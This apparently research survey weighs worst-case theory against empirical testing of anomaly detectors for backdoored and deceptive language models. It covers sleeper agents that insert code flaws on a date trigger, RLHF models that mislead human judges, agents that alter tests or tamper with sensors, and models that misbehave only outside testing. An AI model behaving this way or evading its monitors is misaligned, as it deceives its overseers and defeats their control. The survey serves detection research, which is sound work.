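Many of the networks that breakers describe have never existed. Nobody has trained a predictor that works like a Bayes net, or one that hides its trigger in an obfuscated circuit. A breaker only has to make such a network plausible, but a developer choosing a detector also wants to know whether detectors that fail on imagined networks fail on real ones. A counterexample does not have to predict a real failure. In *My research methodology*, Christiano rejects a training method because of one failure story, although he says he does not know if or when it will happen. But if such failures never appeared in trained networks, developers would have little reason to give up a useful detector because of them.

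A counterexample has successfully predicted a failure if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone stated it before the result came in.
2. It concerns a particular kind of detector, such as one that measures how far activations are from their average.
3. A detector of that kind fails on a trained network, for the reason that the counterexample gives.

The first condition excludes stories written to fit a known failure. The second excludes the claim that every detector fails somewhere, which is nearly always true but doesn't help anyone choose a detector. The third excludes coincidences. For example, Johnston and colleagues' poor results on a flawed set of science questions do not support a story about deception.

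Few of the experiments below set out to test a counterexample, so the match between prediction and test is sometimes loose.

| Prediction | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal outputs may come from the same internal processing as normal ones, leaving a detector nothing unusual to find (Christiano) | Language models with triggers planted during pretraining | Triggers and ordinary language processing shared three to six of their ten most important components | Undecided, because nobody ran a detector |
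| A detector that measures distance from the average will flag unusual inputs that the network handles normally (Xu) | Harmless text in Swahili | The detector flagged 98.4% of it, but only 7.6% after seeing 20 examples | Successful, though the repair was easy |
| A readout trained on easy examples may learn something that merely coincides with the right answer (Christiano, Cotra and Xu) | Probes for injected instructions, tried on harmless look-alikes | The probes flagged most of them | Successful in outline |
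| The same | A probe on models with a planted habit of sabotage | AUROC of 0.993 | Unsuccessful |
| The same | A similar probe on a model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it | Little better than guessing | The probe failed, but nobody knows why |
| A detector based on explanations will flag a legitimate new defence (Matolcsi) | None, since nobody has built such a detector | None | Undecided |

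### Triggers that use ordinary language circuits

In his comparison with the Fermat primality test, Christiano described tampering that meets the same internal condition as normal operation. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found a milder version of this in trained models. They studied GAPERON, a family of language models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Its developers had put two harmless triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words, into the training text. The triggers make the models continue an English passage in French or German, depending on which one is used. The models learned this during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Most experimenters instead add a backdoor to a finished model.

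Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another, and a language model has hundreds of them.) They used a method called activation patching:

1. Give the model English passages followed by the real trigger, and record each head's average output.
2. Give it English passages followed by a fake trigger, made of other Latin words of matching length.
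3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much more probable the correct French or German continuation becomes.

They then compared French and German passages with English ones, without any triggers, to find the heads that normally tell the model which language to write in. For each comparison they listed the ten heads with the largest effects. They measured the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of ten share x heads,

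J = x / (20 − x).

The overlap between trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random lists would overlap by less than 0.01 on average and would share five heads less than once in a million draws. The model also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so planting the triggers had not created those heads.

Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German, both after a trigger and in ordinary German text. It made little difference to French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models had trained on so much French that they had other ways of producing it.

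Lasnier and colleagues infer that detectors that look for unusual activations would miss this kind of trigger, because it works through the model's normal machinery. A breaker could have described the same failure. But they did not run an anomaly detector, and some of their own results suggest that one might succeed. At least four of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. The models also represented the trigger internally in the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers, well before most of these heads, so a detector that reads early layers might find it.

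The shared heads could still reveal the trigger, because French heads becoming active in the middle of an English passage may be unusual enough for the Mahalanobis distance to flag. This depends on how often texts in the trusted set switch languages. Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour. They studied only language switching in one family of models, so they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits in the same way.

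Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that backdoors that cause refusals also reuse existing circuits, because a model already needs some way to refuse dangerous requests. These backdoors were harder to suppress than most others, but they were not always hard to detect. Across six models, a classifier trained on a different backdoor had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.90 on them. If the suspicion is right, reusing existing circuits does not guarantee that a trigger escapes detection.

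### False alarms on harmless novelty

Xu's example of a network that adds numbers larger than any in its training data was a counterexample to detectors that measure only how unusual an input is. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports a real case, in which a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili samples. Adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to the data that defined "normal" reduced this to 7.6%, and the detector still caught about as much misbehaviour as before.

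Just a few samples of Swahili removed most of the alarms, so the unfamiliar language had probably caused them, as Xu had argued. This is the clearest successful prediction in the table. It also supports his suggestion to add harmless new cases to a permitted list, although the Swahili samples may not reduce alarms on the next unfamiliar kind of input.

The same detectors could also miss real failures. Even the best caught very few cases of insecure code or of deception in a model's calls to other software, so an operator could receive an alarm for nearly every harmless Swahili prompt but almost none for insecure code.

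EleutherAI's plots of activations suggest how a detector can confuse novelty with abnormality. In a middle layer of Mistral, on questions about the populations of cities, Bob's questions differed from Alice's mainly along the direction in which activations varied most. Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones along the direction with the second most variation. A detector that outputs a single distance from the trusted set combines these two separate differences.

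Functional attribution also detects images unlike the training data. Keenan and colleagues present this as a strength, but a network may be classifying such an image by its usual method, in which case the detection is a false alarm. In their plot of how the losses on different images correlate, images with triggers, adversarial images and unfamiliar images form separate groups. The single score does not distinguish false alarms from real ones, but an operator who looked at the whole pattern of correlations might be able to.

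Ordinary safety training can cause similar confusion. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a detector that compares a model's activations on a prompt before and after further training. It flags the prompt if the difference is larger than for 98% of 5,000 ordinary prompts. Harmful requests without a trigger were often flagged, and sometimes produced larger differences than requests with a trigger. The further training had taught the models both to behave safely and to respond to the trigger, and both changed the activations. The paper calls the method impractical.

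### Probes that learn the wrong thing

The human simulator, which outputs what people would believe anyway, is one example of a more general failure. A readout trained on labelled examples may learn something that fits the labels as well as the intended answer does. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes such a failure in probes that look for instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. Earlier researchers had reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on held-out conversations.

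In the usual test, the normal examples are other moments in conversations that contain an attack. A probe can do well on these without learning to distinguish injected instructions from harmless material that resembles them. When standard probes were tested on such harmless material in six open models from four families, they flagged most of it.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a related problem in probes that detect harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly outperformed methods that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of this advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

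These results only roughly match the 2021 counterexample, because the probes raised false alarms, whereas a human simulator would fail to report tampering. People who train classifiers had also documented such shortcuts before Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the vault. Someone with experience of ordinary classifiers could have made the same prediction without considering the worst case, so the results are weak evidence for the builder–breaker method in particular.

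### Why sleeper agents were easy to catch

A readout can also generalise much better than the counterexample suggests. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", language models that answer coding questions normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when it gives 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), its researchers built a detector from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The method has three steps:

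1. Record the model's activations at the end of each text, at a middle layer.
2. Subtract the activations for "yes" from those for "no", which gives a direction, u.
3. For a new prompt with activations h, compute the score u · h before the model writes anything.

Neither text contains a year or any code, but the score separated prompts that would lead to sabotage from others with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents built from other models, with other triggers and a different bad behaviour.

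The researchers suspected that their result might be misleading, so they ran several checks. The probe found no difference in a model that had not been through the sleeper-agent training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, as did most random directions. But probes built from questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to danger, reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

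They found an explanation in the activations in the middle of the model, where the difference between coding prompts that would lead to sabotage and those that would not was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The year had little effect on activations for other questions, so the difference seemed to reflect the coming sabotage and not just the date. With such a large difference, many simple methods would have worked.

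Anthropic warned that the difference might be so large because of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. Training a model to behave in opposite ways depending on one cue could cause it to develop a single, prominent switch. A model that became deceptive on its own might weigh many cues and have no such switch. Anthropic hoped that deception would still leave a detectable difference, but called this an open question.

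Similar probes were less successful when later tried elsewhere. EleutherAI trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, because Bob in its quirky models is mistaken rather than malicious. On Mistral, the probe's average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance.

Mahmoud and colleagues built a closer copy of the original, using 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you trying to deceive the user?", and tested it on their six backdoored models. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.396 to 0.672. On the refusal backdoor, it scored 0.849 on Gemma 3 12B but 0.309 on Llama 3.1 8B. The lower score means the probe usually ranked clean prompts above triggered ones, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.691. But an operator without labelled triggers could not have known to reverse it.

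The sleeper-agent result therefore depended on the model and the behaviour, even among planted backdoors. Nobody has shown that the failed probes had learned what a person would believe, so their failures do not confirm the human simulator story. Some of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors only make a model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and there is no obvious reason why a direction derived from questions about honesty and danger should respond to that.

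### Models that game their measurements

Christiano's 2021 story about cameras also includes a prediction about AI systems' behavior that people can check without testing any detector. In the *My research methodology* version, the AI system finds a plan to covertly gather resources and use them to fake the footage that people rate, because a fake can look much better than any future the system could really bring about. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. In a more concrete variation, an agent assigned to design a computing cluster corrupts the benchmarks its developers use to judge the design.

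Language models have since learned a less dramatic form of this behaviour. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training models to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of. The researchers paid people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The judges had three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

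| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward designed for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human judges approved of more outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But after RLHF, wrong programs could pass all of a judge's three to five tests, and they were harder to read. In one comparison, the later model's program passed only 26.8% of the original benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the judges could more easily see what was wrong with the earlier program.

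When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause, as in Christiano's story. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, and they did not need to interfere with a sensor, because human judgement was the measurement. These results make Christiano's story about model behaviour more credible, but they do not by themselves show that a particular detector would miss that behaviour.

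The researchers did test one detector, however. They tried to improve the sleeper-agent probe by training a small network on the activations and searching for the best layer and settings. The resulting detector worked well on a sleeper agent, but on their own model, even the best version was not much better than guessing at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

This is valuable evidence because nobody planted the behaviour. A detector's success on a planted backdoor may be a poor predictor of whether it would catch a failure like this one.

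The experiment does not show which counterexample the failure supports. The model may have had no single switch for misleading people, as Anthropic had feared. Or its activations may often not have represented that its programs were wrong. In that case no detector could have read this from them, and the failure would not count under Christiano and colleagues' rules for counterexamples. Or the same learned mechanisms may have produced both the right and the wrong outputs, leaving no separate mechanism to detect.

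### Whether the imagined networks are too simple

Critics of the builder–breaker method object that its networks are unrealistic. Christiano acknowledges that real networks do not learn to simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms, as the networks in his stories do. He still expects powerful models to take steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence or modelling physics at some level of abstraction. He therefore doubts that a method that fails when a network's reasoning is simple would work when the reasoning is complicated, and he has seen no proposal that relies on a network being complicated.

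A small invented network shows where this reply is open to challenge. Suppose that two activations always take the value 1 or −1, with each value equally common. On normal inputs the two are equal, and on triggered inputs they are opposite. A linear probe computes u₁a + u₂b from the activations a and b. Its possible scores are

- u₁ + u₂ and −(u₁ + u₂) on normal inputs, and
- u₁ − u₂ and −(u₁ − u₂) on triggered inputs.

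Both sets of scores are symmetric around zero, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance would easily detect the trigger, because the two activations never differ on trusted inputs. A breaker could use this extremely simple network to reject linear probes altogether. Yet a linear probe was almost perfect on the sleeper agents, which are far more complicated. Training had given them a prominent switch that the invented network lacks.

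Christiano could answer that he wants a method that works reliably, not just on one kind of model. Similar probes did badly on several other models, which is consistent with this weaker claim. But nobody has shown that the probes failed because those models resembled the breaker's simple network. They could equally have failed because they were never suited to detecting the behaviours in question.

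His reply also includes an argument about size. A bigger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have that property in every part. The consequences depend on what a detector needs. If each of 50 parts independently has a 10% chance of showing a trace of an abnormal mechanism, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

If a detector needs a trace in every one of 50 parts, and each part has a 90% chance of showing one, the detector succeeds only 0.5% of the time. A detector that needs only one trace could instead benefit from complexity, contrary to Christiano's general expectation. But more parts also produce more false alarms. If each part has a 1% chance of looking abnormal on a harmless input, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. These figures assume that the parts are independent, which real parts are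 not, and an adversary might suppress all the traces together.

A commenter on *My research methodology* raised a different doubt, using bridges as a comparison. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, but real bridges rarely collapse on completion because engineers do not choose designs at random. Similarly, it may not matter that many conceivable networks would defeat a detector if training almost never produces them. Another commenter replied that the comparison assumes somebody can already sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody could yet do the equivalent for AI alignment. A third said that bridges often collapsed before engineers had seen thousands of them and developed exact models.

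Training sometimes produces the kind of case that a breaker would choose. Mahmoud and colleagues found internal features that many planted backdoors share, but they also reproduced an "inductive" backdoor, in which a model extends a pattern to questions outside its training. The training data linked the year 2027 with Israel and the years 2024 to 2026 with food from other countries. When a question dated 2027 asked for the best intelligence agency in the world, the model favoured Mossad. The shared features were not strongly active, and changing them did not reliably control the behaviour. The only two features that did reliably control it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. People can also use training to produce contrived cases deliberately. Keenan and colleagues note that adversaries have disguised abnormal processing from detectors that read activations.

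Current networks can provide only limited evidence against the more ambitious stories. Christiano rejects a story if it depends on a model too weak to worry about, but he allows simple imagined models to be very capable. If a story concerns a system that understands the world much better than its developers do, a probe's success on a 2024 language model does not refute it, nor does a failure confirm it.

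Training can easily produce the failures that have appeared so far. A network will encounter new inputs, and a readout will learn a shortcut if its examples allow one. Reusing language heads for a trigger is probably easier than building new ones. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuit, so that circuit is a much weaker reason to give up a detector unless someone is trying to evade the detector.

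## What a measured detection rate can and cannot promise

Even if a detector catches nearly every abnormal case in tests on trained networks, whether an operator should rely on it depends on how much harm a miss could do. In a low-stakes setting, no single miss does much harm, and people have time to notice a series of misses and correct the cause. In a high-stakes setting, one miss could do irreversible harm, for example by letting an AI system escape its operators' control. Because a detection rate is an average over many cases, defenders of the worst-case standard doubt that it can justify trust when the stakes are high.

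### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose that a detector faces n abnormal inputs and flags them all. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this chance less than 5% are ruled out with 95% confidence. The largest remaining value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a miss, the bound on the miss rate is about 0.03%. A single miss in the 10,000 would raise it to about 0.047%.

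An operator also has to consider how many abnormal inputs the detector will face in use. If the true miss rate were 0.03% and one abnormal input arrived every day for ten years, the chance of at least one miss would be about 67%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about one in 365,000, and testers would need about 1.1 million trials without a miss to establish it.

The trials must also be independent samples of whatever the detection rate is meant to cover. Ten thousand triggered prompts for one backdoored network are good evidence about that backdoor, but they count as only one trial of whether the detector will catch the next backdoor. Success on all 56 models in AuditBench would put an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate, and only for models that resemble a random draw from the same source.

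### How many alarms are real

A detector can have a high detection rate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 out of a million episodes are abnormal, where an episode is a single task or conversation. A detector that catches 95% of the abnormal episodes and raises a false alarm on 1% of the normal ones would catch 9 or 10 anomalies and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need nearly 1,700 hours.

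A lower false alarm rate would help, but testers need more normal examples to establish it. The table holds the detection rate at 95%, although a stricter threshold would usually lower it.

| False alarm rate | False alarms in a million episodes | Share of alarms that are real | Normal test cases needed, with no false alarm, to establish the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 300 |
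| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about half | 300,000 |

The detector would also have a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten anomalies. The operator could add a second, independent check that removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. Reviewers would then see about 100 false alarms and 9 real anomalies, but the chance of missing at least one anomaly would rise to 64%.

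### When the inputs change or the model chooses its moment

Both calculations assume that the cases in deployment resemble the cases in the test. A detector's overall miss rate is

sum over kinds of abnormal case of (share of that kind) × (miss rate on that kind),

and the shares can change even if the detector does not. Imagine a detector that catches every case of a common kind and misses 80% of a rare kind, which makes up one in 100,000 abnormal cases in the test. Ten thousand trials would produce no misses about 92% of the time. The resulting bound of 0.03% would be correct, since the true miss rate is 0.0008%. If the rare kind later grows to a tenth of all abnormal cases, the miss rate becomes 8%, more than 250 times the bound.

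False alarm rates can change in the same way. If 1% of the million episodes were in a language the detector nearly always flagged, as one detector did with Swahili, false alarms would nearly double.

A model that can recognise the rare kind of case can misbehave only in those cases, and the detector will then miss 80% of its attempts, however rare the cases are. The operator therefore needs to know the miss rate on the cases the model would choose, which may be far above the average.

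The model may also do nothing wrong during the test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that checks the date, like the one in Filan's example, and behaves normally until 2032. Inputs from 2025 would never trigger the bad behavior, so testing more of them would not reveal it. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it was in a test.

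### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Worst-case theorists have therefore looked for ways to estimate the probability of a failure before anyone has seen it happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low-probability estimation. They start with a network M, a precisely specified distribution of inputs D, and a yes-or-no test C of the network's output. The task is to estimate

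the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, for a random x from D.

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to draw n random samples and compute the share that fail. If the true probability is far below 1/n, this share is almost always zero, so it can't be used to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Such small probabilities matter because a failure that is extremely rare on one distribution may be common on another. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deception with a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. For example, testers who cannot write a convincing article from 2032 could randomise the president's name and other details, hoping that some combination would convince the model.

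Failures have to be extraordinarily rare under the wide distribution. If no input is more than a trillion times as likely in deployment as under this distribution, a failure with probability 10⁻¹⁸ under it has probability at most 10⁻⁶ in deployment. This bound would hold even for a model that chooses when to fail, as long as the choice depends only on the input. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of failure would have to be very demanding, or the model might meet it by accident on strange inputs.

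The estimate also covers only failures that C recognises. If the model hides a failure by tampering with a sensor, C returns 0. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes combining C with an anomaly detector A, which returns 1 when an output passes C for an unusual reason. Developers would then train the model to reduce the average of max(C, A), so that outputs pass for the usual reason. This plan needs a working anomaly detector and a way to estimate very small averages.

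Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a harmless one, in which the model ranked a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The inputs were random sequences of tokens from sources such as Python code or Spanish text. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times.

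The two best estimators used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution and corrects for the change. For example, suppose a failure can occur only when the input contains a certain word, and one input in a million contains it. A tester who puts the word into 1,000 otherwise typical inputs and sees 250 failures can estimate the failure rate under the original distribution as 0.25 × 10⁻⁶, or one in four million.

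To do this, the tester has to find the word. The other two estimators avoided this search by extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better of the two split the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. This worked better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

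Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods of this kind because estimating an output's probability can be easy even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Their example is a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose 256-bit outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives that output an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

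*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. If one in ten simulated activations passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. On the same small models, this staged estimator did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad. The 2024 method of recombining activations tended to overestimate, so it did better than the staged estimator when underestimates were much worse, as they would be for a catastrophe.

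Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for such zeros with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which an operator would not have. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than guarantees. Their method may, for instance, generate activations that no real text would produce.

Sampling methods already work on larger models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open chat models without trying to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

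Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They altered the activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by orders of magnitude. They could still forecast average and worst-case risk on new requests by pooling estimates from many requests.

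### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate much smaller probabilities by using the network's structure. In its simplest example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who waited to sample a catastrophe would need about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately. A million inputs per condition would give only a rough estimate, because each condition would occur about once. A hundred million per condition would determine each probability to within about 10%, and would still require billions of times fewer inputs in total.

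The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimator therefore needs some account of how the parts of a network are related. The Center illustrates this with a circuit that checks two pairs of bits, (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃), and outputs 1 when both bits in each pair are 1. If each bit is 1 half the time, each pair has a 1/4 chance of being all 1s, and treating the pairs as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both pairs contain x₂. An explanation that includes the shared bit corrects the error without anyone running the circuit.

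In 2025 the Center expressed its hope as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For every type of network there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation of their structure. Given the explanation and any tolerance ε, the estimator should meet three conditions:

1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what random sampling would achieve with that many inputs.
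3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error can be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation. The explanation is a formal object for the algorithm to use, and people may find it as hard to understand as the network. The Center requires the estimator to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, to prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer.

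"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Roughly, it means that an estimate never relies on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output over all 20-bit inputs at 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless it had an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1. This method is appropriate for a model that may be behaving well only because it is being tested, though it would be an odd way to estimate most averages.

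The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling, because some networks may have no structure that would let it do much better. The Center expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure. For practical use, developers would also have to find the explanation, which the Center conjectures they could build during training with about as much compute as the training itself.

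### What has worked on random networks

By 2026, the Center had a strong result for one simple kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random, untrained weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result.

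Their algorithm takes the weights of one such network and estimates its average output on random inputs without running the network. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as means and correlations, and calculates approximate statistics for each layer in turn. Tracking more complicated statistics usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves the same error in time proportional to n/ε² if n is large and ε is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but they expect it to extend to others. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers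 and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked the most complicated statistics did worse than sampling.

The algorithm was especially good at estimating rare events. In one test, it estimated how often an internal value would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. Random sampling with 5,695 samples would almost always estimate such a probability as zero.

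The guarantee covers only the average error over random weights, so it has much the same limits as an average detection rate. The algorithm could be badly wrong about one network in a trillion with little effect on its average error, and training does not choose networks at random. When Wu and colleagues used the algorithm to train a small network, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees do not cover partly trained networks. They expect estimating the behaviour of fully trained networks will probably require access to the training process.

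These methods are much further from working on trained language models, and no operator can yet use them to estimate how often a deployed model will fail. The networks with four hidden layers had about 330,000 weights, while even small chat models have billions, arranged in more complicated ways. The random inputs followed a simple formula, but nobody can write down the distribution of text that people send to a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center reported in 2026 that it had spent very little time thinking concretely about real data. In 2025 it had made progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer and only the final weights trained, but had not fully solved even that case.

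### Where average rates are the right measure

Researchers who favour empirical iteration can accept all of this and reply that many uses of a detector do not require such small probabilities. If the harm from separate misses simply adds up, the expected harm over a period is

number of abnormal cases × miss rate × average harm per miss,

and an operator needs an average rate to calculate it. Suppose that a coding model produces 1,000 programs a month that pass their tests only because the model altered the tests. A detector that catches 95% of them misses 50, and one that catches 97% misses 30. If each miss takes an hour to repair, the second detector saves 20 hours a month. A counterexample that might come up once in a century would hardly affect the choice between them.

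False alarms may also do little harm. If a developer uses a detector to discard suspicious training examples and it also discards 1% of the harmless ones, the developer may lose little, even if nearly all the discarded examples are harmless.

Operators in a low-stakes setting can also deal with changing inputs by continuing to measure. They might have people examine 1,000 random unflagged episodes every week. If none is abnormal, the operators can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of that week's unflagged episodes are. Developers can retrain the model or the detector on any abnormal episodes the reviewers find, and can add harmless flagged cases to the trusted set. With a million episodes a week, a clean sample could still leave about 3,000 abnormal ones undiscovered. That may be acceptable for faulty programs, but not for attempts to disable the monitoring.

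An average detection rate can be useful even when the stakes are high, if a catastrophe requires several abnormal actions and people stop the model after the first alarm. Suppose a plan requires five such actions and the detector catches half of all abnormal actions. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is only about 3%. If the five actions are so similar that the detector catches either all of them or none, that chance is 50%. It could be even higher if the model selects actions that the detector tends to miss.

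## Which way of working has produced more

Since 2021, theorists who hold detectors to the worst-case standard have defined the problem and proved theorems about it, but haven't built a detector that anyone can run on a large neural network. Researchers who iterate on trained networks have built detectors that work very well on some tasks and no better than guessing on others. Nobody assigned equal numbers of people to the two approaches, so these records can't show which would produce more from the same effort. The records also overlap, because each group has used the other's work.

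| Output since 2021 | Worst-case theory | Empirical iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The vault (2021) and MAD (2022) | Mostly taken from the theorists |
| Theory | Proofs of when a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger | An approximate argument for why functional attribution works |
| Tests | Proposals for tests on backdoors | The vault in code, quirky language models |
| Detectors | One for decision trees, none for large networks | Distances between activations, functional attribution |
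| Known failures | Imagined cases that defeat particular proposals | Measured failures, such as those on Llama 3.1 8B |

The theorists' influence on the experiments is clearest in the choice of tests. EleutherAI describes detecting when a model is behaving like Bob, without labelled examples, as an instance of the problem Christiano introduced. Roger and colleagues implemented the vault as a program. Both groups used easy cases as the trusted set and harder ones as the test, after the 2021 report had warned that a reporter trained on easy scenes might fail on hard ones. Researchers who knew only the work on image backdoors would have had less reason to split their data this way.

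### Mechanistic anomaly detection on the back burner

The theorists have made much less progress towards a detector. In June 2026, Winer listed five ingredients of the Alignment Research Center's current plan, which is to estimate how often a model will behave catastrophically and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. He lists MAD last and marks only that ingredient as optional. He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. He says he cannot begin to explain how MAD would work, and he doubts that anyone else at the Center can. MAD is "mostly on the back burner" while the Center works on understanding why models perform well in training.

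The formula in Christiano's 2022 statement of the problem, f(x\*) − E[f], gives only the size of the deviation. A conjecture would also need a definition of a reason, a rule for how a detector divides the deviation between old reasons and new ones, and limits on its running time and error rate. Until someone supplies these details, a breaker has nothing definite to refute, which is why nobody could settle the case of the thief who tampers with both sensors.

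In 2025, before much of the Center's newer work, Matolcsi had made a complaint similar to Winer's. He described many theoretical obstacles to the Center's plans, but was more worried that nobody knew what the planned algorithms could look like.

Both were giving personal views. Winer reports that many of his colleagues are still optimistic that MAD is possible, and he believes that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. There is also a good reason to postpone it, which is that detecting when a model performs well for the wrong reasons requires an account of the right reasons, and the Center can't yet provide one for a trained language model.

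Even if MAD is optional, the Center still faces the problem in the vault. Its plan requires a function that scores a model's outputs, and Winer considers the choice of what to reward the most neglected part of the agenda. The function would have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, much as a detector in the vault has to distinguish a safe diamond from convincing footage of one. *Competing with sampling* proposed using an anomaly detector for cases in which a model fools the function meant to detect catastrophes. Without MAD, the Center would need another way to handle these cases.

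### Why the Center changed its goal

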